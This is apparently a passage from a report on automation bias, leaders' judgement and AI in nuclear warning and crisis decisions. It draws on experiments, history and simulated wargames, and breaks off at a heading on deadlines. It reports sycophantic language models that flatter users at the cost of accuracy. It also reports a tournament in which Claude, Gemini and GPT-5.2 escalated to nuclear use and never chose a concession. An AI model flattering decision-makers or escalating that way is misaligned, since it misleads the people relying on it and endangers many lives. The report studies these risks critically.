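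Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, an officer might overlook a launch on the raw satellite feed because the software had filtered it out. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong alert despite evidence against it. An officer would make this error by reporting an attack because the software flagged one, even though the radar showed nothing.

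### The 1999 flight simulator experiment

In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in 80 students. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when a simulated aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and map were always right.

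Each student faced 100 events. The aid was right about 88 of them, gave no instruction for six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. When the aid gave no instruction, students using it missed 41 percent of the events, compared with only 3 percent for students without an aid. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, even though the gauges or the map contradicted them. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

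The students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they thought it gave correct instructions 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. They still followed its wrong instructions, so warning people that a system makes mistakes may do little to make them check it.

Even so, the group with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the other group. The aid gained them about 11 correct responses when it was right and lost them about six when it was silent or wrong. If the students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong on about one event in five. But this calculation treats all events as equally important. In nuclear warning, one mistaken launch would outweigh any number of faster routine responses, so an aid that improves average performance could still be dangerous.

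Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all of them shut down an engine anyway, although they said afterwards that the computer's message alone did not justify this. In a separate study, 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of those using paper checklists.

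Skitka and her colleagues suggested that people make such errors because they take mental short cuts, put in less effort when they share a task, and may treat a computer as an authority. Aviation Today added that pilots who have not been following events closely may doubt their own understanding before they doubt the machine. People who don't bother to check need a reason to do so, while those who have lost track of events need time and information to catch up.

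### Why better aids can lead to more over-reliance

People have little reason to check a reliable machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Suppose an undetected error is 50 times as bad as the effort of checking an aid. Checking is then worthwhile only if the aid is wrong more than once in 50 times, so a person who checks an aid that is wrong once in 20 times, but not one that is wrong once in 200 times, is behaving sensibly. If an undetected error is a million times as bad as the effort of checking, even an aid that is wrong only once in 100,000 times is worth checking. The danger is that people form their checking habits on ordinary days, when errors do little harm, and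 keep them in a crisis.

People can make fewer mistakes with a more accurate aid even if they over-rely on it more. If an aid is wrong 100 times in 1,000 and its users catch 80 percent of the errors, 20 get through. If a better aid is wrong ten times in 1,000 and its users catch 20 percent of the errors, eight get through. Fewer errors get through with the better aid, but each error it makes is four times as likely to go unnoticed.

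Early warning is an extreme case because false alarms can be so rare. The imaginary sensor in the earlier example raised one about once in 27 years, so many officers would serve their whole careers without seeing one. Experience would not necessarily protect them from complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not overcome it.

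### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how much adults relied on AI in a military task. They surveyed about 9,000 people, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only urban adults.

Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They began with five practice rounds, learning after each answer whether it was correct. Ten test rounds followed, with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and some features partly or completely hidden. After their first answer, participants usually received advice and could then change their answer.

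The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers said the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still in testing and training. They also chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong. This made eight combinations. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index of AI background. After advice from an AI, people with the lowest scores changed their answers 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent near the average score, which was only about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, then fell to 16 percent among people with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about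 a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, people who know almost nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot come closer to trusting it the right amount.

The evidence for this is weaker than the curve suggests. The researchers counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the curve shows how much people relied on the AI, not how often they did so mistakenly. The differences are also only a few percentage points, and few people were at the top of the scale. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Some better evidence of calibration comes from people who had done badly during practice. As their AI background increased, the share who used the AI's advice correctly rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

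Some of the reliance on AI in this study may have been reasonable, because a person who is guessing loses little by following advice. Participants identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, and guessing would have produced 2.5. Those who got none right later changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent of the time for those who got all five right.

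### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They had invited 529 cadets from a required course, offering a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

The study measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

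| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Followed wrong AI advice when the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | 44.4% (229 of 516) |
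| Changed answer, as a share of all rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |

The 9.0 and 3.9 percent figures understate the risk from wrong AI advice because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it misled the public about one time in six and the cadets about one time in 12. By either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice.

The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. If the AI was right in half of the 1,592 rounds, 718 cases of aversion would mean that the public rejected correct advice nine times out of ten. The count probably includes people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and so had nothing to change. This weakens the paper's conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not distinguish people who distrusted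 the AI from people who were confident in their first answer.

The paper reports two different sets of switching rates. In its tables, the public changed their answers in 23 percent of rounds with advice and the cadets in 14 percent, counting changes for better or worse. The text gives 11.6 percent for the public and 6.5 percent for the cadets, about half as large, without explaining the difference. Including the rounds without advice would not account for it, because that would lower the table figures only to about 20 and 12 percent. In both sets, cadets changed their answers roughly 40 percent less often than the public.

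Only the smaller set shows how people responded to different advisers. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told testing was still under way. They changed their answers about as often for an AI adviser (6.5 percent) as for a human one (6.1 percent). Among the public, the rate stayed between 11.1 and 12.1 percent regardless of the adviser's testing status or whether it was an AI or a human.

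The cadets trusted advisers more when they were described as well tested, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of calibrated trust. The cadets' response was sensible given what they knew, but those advisers were no more accurate than the others, because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random. If the armed forces certified a faulty warning program as thoroughly tested, officers who relied on such descriptions, as the cadets did, might trust it more than officers who ignored them.

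It is not clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped, but the cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, and West Point selects its students. Timing may also matter, because the public answered the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely available, though Kahn and colleagues argue that the task does not depend on knowledge of technology. The cadets still did better after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. But AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI.

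The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but less likely to think AI was more accurate than people. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). The study also tested only errors of commission, because participants could not change an answer unless they had received advice.

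### Two shootdowns with opposite causes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn report that the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones had failed. Horowitz describes the accidents as cases of automation bias caused by false confidence in that system.

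Established practice favoured the automated settings, so the crews' trust was not entirely their own choice. Kahn and colleagues distinguish an operator's bias from procedures that require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Training individual operators would do little to counter such procedures, because well-trained soldiers follow them.

In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement under extreme stress. They present the case as algorithm aversion, although distrust of the computer may not have been the cause. The US Navy's investigation found that the system had recorded the airliner climbing while crew members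 reported it descending, which suggests that they misread or misremembered the display.

In both years, crews fired at aircraft that posed no threat. They might have spared the two military aircraft if they had doubted the machine more, and the airliner if they had paid the machine more attention. A general instruction to trust computers less would therefore prevent some accidents and cause others. In a warning centre, automation bias could lead an officer to report a false alarm as an attack, but algorithm aversion could lead the same officer to dismiss software that had correctly identified the alarm as false.

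### Horowitz's three stages

Horowitz proposes that trust in a new technology often passes through three stages. In the first, called the automation bias period, people believe the technology works better than it does. Disappointments and accidents then lead to a trust gap, in which the technology keeps improving but people think it is worse than it is. In the final stage, called calibration, knowledge and experience make people's beliefs match the technology's actual performance.

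He illustrates the trust gap with the American Civil War, in which leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to repeating and breech-loading rifles that already worked well. In a more recent survey, soldiers preferred air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones with identical capabilities.

Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous for strategic stability. A military might rely on immature warning software, or take risks in a crisis because it overestimated its ability to track an enemy's forces. A future officer in Petrov's position might also leave the judgement to the machine. In the second stage, officers might ignore software that could have revealed a false alarm. Horowitz suggests that a small trust gap could be useful in missile warning, because some doubt about even a good algorithm protects against automation bias. This doubt would slow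 the response to a real attack, but the delay matters less to a state whose submarines can retaliate later.

The three stages are a conceptual model, and Horowitz does not claim that every technology follows them. The survey of 9,000 people does not confirm the model, because it compared people with different levels of knowledge at one time, while the model describes how a whole community changes over time. The least knowledgeable people in the survey were also wary of AI, whereas the community in the model begins with too much trust.

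Officers may struggle to learn how much to trust a nuclear warning system, because they can practise on test launches and simulations but not on real attacks. Each major update could also change the kinds of mistakes the software makes, so an officer who had learned the old version's weaknesses might trust the new one in situations where it fails.

### What training and design can do

In a study of individuals and two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong automated advice) but not errors of omission (missing problems the automation didn't flag). One possible reason is that nothing prompts people to check for a problem when the software raises no alert, whereas they can question a wrong instruction. A warning centre could therefore have officers inspect the raw sensor data at fixed times, whether or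 not the software has raised an alert.

Crews of two were as likely as individuals to miss events and to follow wrong instructions. People who rely on the same machine, and on each other, may not decide independently. If two people did decide independently, and each followed wrong advice 65 percent of the time, both would follow it only 42 percent of the time. A rule requiring two officers to approve a warning would provide less protection than it appears to if both had seen only the software's conclusion.

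A sense of responsibility may make people more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied airline pilots and found that those who felt accountable for their performance were more likely to check the automation and less likely to make errors. However, the researchers' attempts to make pilots feel more accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Being careful may make pilots feel accountable, rather than the other way around, in which case telling a nuclear command officer that he is responsible would change little. Pilots also sometimes remembered seeing evidence that had not been there, so an officer's report that he had checked the radar would not prove that he had.

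Horowitz recommends training everyone who uses AI advice, from warning officers to senior policymakers, in what algorithms can and cannot do. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also recommend combining training with design and changes to organisational processes. Trainers could include exercises in which the software is wrong, because officers may not encounter an error in routine work. They would also need exercises in which the software is right and an officer's first impression is wrong, or the training might replace automation bias with aversion to algorithms.

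Designers can make checking easier. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies. The cadet paper cites this review for the finding that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. The cadet paper also warns that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Explainability, the extent to which people can find out why a system gave a particular output, is not enough by itself, because an officer may accept a convincing explanation instead of looking at the radar.

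A warning display could show what each sensor had detected without recommending a conclusion. It could also ask officers for their own assessment before showing the software's. Participants in the aircraft studies gave their own answer first, which may be one reason they followed wrong advice less often than the students in the flight simulator. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so the studies do not prove that the order matters. Asking people to answer first could also make them defend that answer too stubbornly.

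These safeguards take time. A two-minute independent check would use a fifth of the ten minutes a leader has. Officers could do some of this work in advance by agreeing on which combinations of readings to treat as unconfirmed.

### From a duty officer to a president

The experimental evidence applies best to officers and analysts who watch screens, sort images and often receive machine advice. Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification partly because fairly junior military staff do it, rather than senior White House officials. That made a sample of the public more suitable for their purpose, but it limits what the result can show about a president.

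The students in the flight simulator dealt with 100 events, and participants in the aircraft studies had five practice rounds with feedback. A president deciding whether to retaliate would not have such repeated experience, may be using the advice for the first time, and can't try again after a mistake. Loss of vigilance after months of correct alerts would therefore affect the warning staff more than the president, but the staff's errors could still reach the president through the briefing.

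The experiments also had right answers that participants could check. The gauges in the flight simulator were always correct, and Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder aircraft rounds because people could not verify the advice. A president has no such gauge. An enemy may have disabled a radar that reports nothing, so nobody could tell at the time whether following the software was a mistake.

Higher stakes could make a president more careful than a student earning course credit, but most pilots in a realistic simulator shut down the engine even though they knew what a careful response required. Time pressure and prior beliefs could make a leader trust a machine more or less. In the nine-country study, people who had done badly during practice relied more on AI advice. A president who had never learned to interpret warning data might likewise depend heavily on human or machine advisers,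 while a confident one might ignore them.

Whether advice comes from a machine may matter less to a president than to an officer at a console, because the president will probably hear it from a general. If the general does not mention that software produced it, the president may judge the general's reliability and never consider the software's. Researchers could test this with former officials in a simulated warning conference. One group would hear a wrong assessment from a human analyst, a second would hear the same assessment labelled as AI output, and a third would see only the sensor reports. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the label, and comparing them with the third would show how much any confident assessment sways people. The officials would know that no missiles were coming, but their responses would be more relevant to a president's decision than those of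 students identifying aircraft.

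## What machine advice does to leaders' thinking

A president has no reliable way to check a warning, so much depends on what the president already believes and feels. The way software presents information can strengthen or weaken those beliefs, even if all the information is true.

### A leader's state of mind before any advice

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that many conflicts arise from how leaders perceive other states rather than from real clashes of interest. A leader who sees a rival's arms build-up as aggression will favour a hard response, while one who sees it as a sign of fear may try to reassure the rival.

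Some leaders assume that a rival is hostile and deceitful whatever it does. Suppose a leader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a rival plans to attack, and the rival then offers talks. If peaceful rivals make such offers 60 percent of the time and hostile ones 20 percent of the time, the estimate should fall to 57 percent. But if the leader assumes that hostile rivals offer talks as a trick just as often as peaceful rivals offer them sincerely, the estimate stays at 80 percent.

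Soon after the attacks of September 2001, the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues prompted nearly 1,000 Americans to feel either fear or anger about terrorism. The frightened people gave higher estimates of future risks than the angry ones. If leaders react like the public, fear could make a false alarm more convincing, and anger could make escalation seem safer than it is. Time pressure adds to the problem because, as Horowitz points out, it makes people rely more on fast, intuitive judgement, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1.

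Leaders also decide in groups. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop on the pressures involved, held by the European Leadership Network, an association of past, present and future European leaders. Participants said that once a group has reached a provisional consensus, anyone who reopens the question suffers socially for it. They also thought leaders might choose the course that would be easiest to defend afterwards, even if the evidence better supported another. Failing to respond to a real attack would be harder to defend than overreacting to a false alarm.

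### The Cuban Missile Crisis

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Four weeks earlier, American intelligence agencies had judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put such missiles there, because doing so would break with Soviet practice.

Kennedy was angry because Soviet officials had assured him that they would send no offensive missiles. He also risked being blamed for weakness. In September he had publicly warned the Soviet Union against sending such missiles, and congressional elections were three weeks away.

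On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike. But they had six days before he announced a decision, during which the air force admitted it could not promise to destroy every missile, and support moved to a naval blockade. Kennedy stayed away from some of the meetings so that his advisers would speak more freely. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, told him that a blockade would be almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

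The extra time did not correct every mistake. The Americans greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and did not know that nuclear warheads for short-range weapons had already arrived. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba fired a missile without Moscow's permission and shot down an American spy plane over the island. Some American advisers thought Moscow had decided to escalate. Kennedy held back the air strike that his advisers had planned for such a case. The next day, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

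### A single score can hide disagreement

Suppose three estimates of the chance of an attack are 5, 5 and 80 percent. Their average is 30 percent, the same as if all three had been 30 percent. A leader who saw only the average would not know to ask about the 80 percent, which might come from a stolen war plan or from a broken sensor.

Participants in the European workshop worried that leaders would treat a program's likelihood estimates as objective truth, especially when the estimates matched their own intuition. One participant said that a low predicted probability of conflict might tempt leaders into riskier strategies.

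There is some experimental evidence on confidence scores, but it comes from a civilian task. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, online workers used an AI model to predict people's incomes. Seeing the model's confidence helped the workers judge when to trust it but did not make their decisions more accurate. Engineers can check income predictions against real incomes but cannot do the same for predictions of nuclear attack, so a score of 80 percent for an attack might mean much less than it appears to.

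### A ranked menu can narrow the options

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure menus of options that neglect "creative, human-centered solutions". The article is opinion and offers no experiment, but the Cuban missile crisis makes the danger easy to imagine. If a program had ranked the options on 16 October by how quickly they would remove the missiles, an air strike would probably have come first, because a blockade could not remove missiles already on the island. A program asked for ways to attack Cuba would probably not have suggested withdrawing American missiles from Turkey, which became part of the settlement.

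Human planners also prepare lists of options, and theirs can be just as narrow. A program might make the problem worse if its ranking looked like the result of a calculation and advisers had no time to ask what it had left out.

The wording of an option can matter as much as its rank. In a 1981 experiment, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result and the other was a gamble. When the researchers described the certain result as saving 200 people, 72 percent of the students chose it. When they described the same result as 400 deaths, only 22 percent did. An AI system's use of "cities saved" or "cities lost" might sway a leader in the same way, although a president's advisers could reword the question.

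### Summaries that agree with the reader

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. This can make a model sycophantic, meaning it agrees with users at the expense of accuracy. Human advisers can be sycophantic too, and participants in the European workshop described military and intelligence staff who tell leaders what they want to hear.

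The experimental evidence on sycophantic chatbots concerns private life. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Sycophantic answers made people more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more trusting of the model. A leader reading a summary of a rival's behaviour has much more help in spotting errors, but may be just as pleased to be told that he is right.

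Suppose a leader correctly judges whether a rival is bluffing 60 percent of the time, and a program whose errors are independent of his does so 80 percent of the time. They will agree in 56 percent of cases and be right in 86 percent of those. If the leader follows the program only when it agrees with him, he will do what he would have done anyway, so his decisions will be no better. A program that always agreed with him would be worse than useless, because he might feel 86 percent sure every time and still be right only 60 percent of the time.

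### Forged images and recordings

During the Cuban missile crisis, the American ambassador to the United Nations showed the Security Council photographs of the missile sites. Such photographs would be easier to dispute today. In July 2026, Google briefly released a Google Earth tool that let anyone create fake satellite images. Fake pictures of fires on Kharg Island, the site of Iran's main oil terminal, appeared within a day, according to *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey report from the American Institute for Security and Technology (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026).

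Leaders may scrutinize a forgery less if it confirms their suspicions. Forgeries can also make people doubt genuine evidence, including evidence that a rival is not preparing to attack. Large nuclear powers can check a public image against their own satellite images, so the danger is probably greater for states with few satellites, or when a frightened public demands a response before anyone has checked.

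In a 2021 study, Nils Köbis and colleagues found that participants could not reliably recognise forged videos but thought they could. The study did not test whether forgeries make people more suspicious of a foreign state. The second round of the European simulation included forged media, but Pogrebna and Paul did not measure its effect separately.

### RYAN and the Able Archer exercise

The Soviet intelligence programme RYAN (short for the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), which was running at the time of Petrov's false alarm, combined a list of warning signs with a computer model. KGB officers abroad had to watch for signs such as lights burning late in government offices and unusual efforts to collect blood. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, later said that officers reported alarming details they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Anyone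 in Moscow who did not know this could have mistaken the reports for independent evidence of an attack.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes the computer model. A special KGB unit ran the model, which was supposed to measure the balance of power objectively and warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that striking first might be justified. Sweeney quotes an article, attached to an American memo, that called the results of a computerised Soviet method "highly objective, empirically provable". But even a perfect measure of relative strength could not show whether the United States intended to attack.

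In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. According to *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), the exercise began from a fictional war in which Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons. In the scenario, NATO responded with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe.

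The real Soviet Union put its air forces in Germany and Poland on heightened alert during the exercise. It also moved nuclear weapons out of storage and suspended air traffic, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer, advised against responding. The board thought that the officers in charge of the exercise were right to do nothing but had acted on instinct, because nobody had warned them that Soviet thinking might have changed.

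Historians disagree about how close this came to war. In a passage reproduced by the National Security Archive, the board had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and it believed that at least some Soviet forces were preparing to strike first or counterattack. Miles, who used archives from former Warsaw Pact states, argues that Soviet leaders never considered a pre-emptive strike. He found that RYAN was still little more than a research project in 1983 and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later Soviet leader, said privately that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. In June 1983 he told a former American ambassador that war might happen through miscalculation.

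The two sides are partly answering different questions. Soviet leaders could have feared the United States in general without believing that this exercise was the start of an attack, and commanders could have raised the alert as a precaution. Miles's sources are closer to the people whose beliefs are in dispute, so his case against a near-war is stronger than the board's case for one. But the Soviet alerts still need explaining, and many Soviet military records remain closed. If Miles is right about RYAN, its computer cannot have added much to any fear in November 1983. The programme is better evidence of how Soviet officials hoped to use a computer than of how it affected what they did.

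### What the European workshop found

Pogrebna and Paul's participants included former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. They split into groups and worked through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. In the first round they had only diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussions. In the second, the organisers added AI-generated misinformation, forged media and cyber disruptions. In the third, software also flagged points where bias might affect a decision, but did not recommend what to do.

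The participants identified seven biases. One was the illusion of control, the belief that a leader can escalate in small steps and always pull back. Another was seeing one's own preparations as defensive and a rival's identical preparations as aggressive. The other five were assuming bad faith, misreading ambiguous signals, deferring to the group or its senior members, overconfidence, and worst-case thinking.

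Groups tended to treat the AI's output as support when it matched their expectations ("It confirmed what we were already thinking") and to set it aside when it did not. Participants noticed that graphs and sliders made the output seem credible even when they could not see the reasoning. Pogrebna and Paul conclude that AI is a "bias modulator", which can strengthen or weaken human biases depending on how people use it.

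This evidence is suggestive at best. The report gives participants' reflections and no measured effects, so it does not show how often the AI changed a decision or whether the bias warnings helped. Because every group completed the rounds in the same order, any improvement in the third could have come from practice. Participants had also been asked to look for bias, so they were likely to find it. Their account of selective trust is still plausible, because it fits what Jervis wrote about expectations long before such software existed.

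### A survey of American practitioners

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Of these, 87 percent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Ninety-six percent agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Only 42 respondents answered the section on nuclear weapons. When they ranked the risks of AI in nuclear systems, 62 percent put mistaken or ambiguous AI-assisted warnings in their top three. The same share included automation bias under time pressure, and 52 percent included limited transparency. Half were concerned about adding AI to NC3, 21 percent were positive, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views. In written answers, respondents worried more about accidental nuclear use than about a deliberate attack.

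In the survey's whole sample, 51 percent rated AI-enabled information operations a high or critical threat to decisions by national leaders. Respondents ranked fake intelligence material that influences policy in a crisis among the highest threats. Yet 73 percent of the sample named intelligence analysis and early warning among the areas that could gain most from AI.

The survey's design limits what these numbers can show. The researchers invited 350 people through professional contacts and recommendations, so people already interested in AI risk were probably more likely to take part. All 42 respondents were based in the United States. Even if they had been a random sample, a result of 62 percent would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The researchers also listed the answers in the same order for everyone, which might have favoured those near the top of a list. The survey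 is useful evidence of what some experienced officials fear, but it does not measure how likely those events are.

### Could AI correct a leader's judgement?

On the other hand, software could expose errors that leaders and advisers already make. Pogrebna and Paul suggest that well-designed tools could show how uncertain their outputs are, offer other explanations and make people spell out their assumptions. Horowitz also finds it plausible that the dangers of AI will make governments more careful. Leaders want to keep control of escalation, and armed forces test their systems because they want them to work. But this caution may not extend to a program that only summarises reports, because people may not think of it as a nuclear system.

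Such a tool might have improved the American response to the Soviet war scare. In May and August 1984, intelligence agencies told the White House that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticised them for explaining away facts that did not fit this view. Australia's main intelligence agency shared the American belief in Soviet superiority, according to The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?*, so an ally's agreement offered little independent reassurance.

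The board wanted analysts to describe each serious explanation in full and give it separate weights for its likelihood and for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts in 1984 had put the chance that Soviet warnings were propaganda at 60 percent, that they came from a Kremlin power struggle at 25 percent, and that they reflected genuine fear at 15 percent. If wrongly rejecting the last explanation would have done 20 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting either of the others, it would have deserved the most attention even though it was the least likely.

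A language model could draft such explanations within minutes and list the evidence against each. Because it would have no career to protect, it could raise objections that a junior officer might keep quiet about. But if it had only the agencies' own reports, it might repeat their assumptions. Leaders might also ignore it. In the earlier example, the leader was right 60 percent of the time, but would have been right 80 percent of the time if he had followed the program even when it disagreed with him.

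Slowing a rushed judgement may be the hardest of these improvements to achieve. Software could require officers to record an alternative explanation for the warning before a warning conference moved on, but this would take up some of the leader's few minutes. Officers might also learn to dismiss such prompts if they appeared in every exercise. Kennedy had six days in the Cuban missile crisis because no missiles were in flight. In a crisis that develops over days, as that one did, advisers would have time to examine the software's suggestions, and a leader could still change course before any alarm sounded.

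## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model that drafts options for a leader might favour some kinds of action over others. Researchers look for such tendencies by putting models in simulated crises and recording what they choose. No state is publicly known to have given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons, so the results matter most for models that might advise leaders or help planners.

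### How the experiments work

A program sends the model a written briefing that describes a crisis, assigns the model a role such as national leader or adviser, and lists the available actions. The model replies with a choice and usually a written reason. Some studies end after one decision, but in a wargame the program works out the consequences, adds them to the briefing and asks for another decision, often with a second model playing the other side.

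Researchers convert the models' choices in these simulations into numbers. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, describe a 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues in which one model played eight nations, each choosing from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. Peace negotiations scored −2 and a nuclear attack scored 60, so 30 peace negotiations would offset one nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at first, with no predictable pattern.

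To find out what affects the choices, researchers change the model, the country, the deadline or the wording and keep everything else the same. They also repeat each run, because a language model's output is partly random and the same briefing can produce different answers.

### A tournament between three models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

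The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had more nuclear warheads, and Beta had a much larger army. In seven scenarios, the two countries competed over issues such as an alliance, mineral deposits or the survival of a government. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither model saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

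The menu had 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. Nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, started at 125. Limited nuclear use, a tactical strike on a military target, scored 450. Any action at 125 or above had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, which raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

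| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's 14 games | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or above (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or above (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used nuclear signalling in every game. In 95 percent of games, at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use (450). This figure may overstate how often a weapon exploded, because it also counts the threats at 850 and 950. All-out war (1,000) occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000.

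Fourteen games per model is a small sample. Claude never reached all-out war, but a model with a 19 percent chance of reaching it in each game would still have about a 5 percent chance of avoiding it in all 14.

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

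The game's rules help to explain this. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game immediately. Threats to destroy cities had their full effect only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both players another reason to use one. A sudden escalation could also win the game before the other side could retaliate, whereas real deterrence depends on the ability to launch a second strike. In one 12-turn game, Claude was 3.98 points ahead on turn 11 when GPT-5.2 threatened its cities and went on to win by knockout.

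### How deadlines changed behaviour

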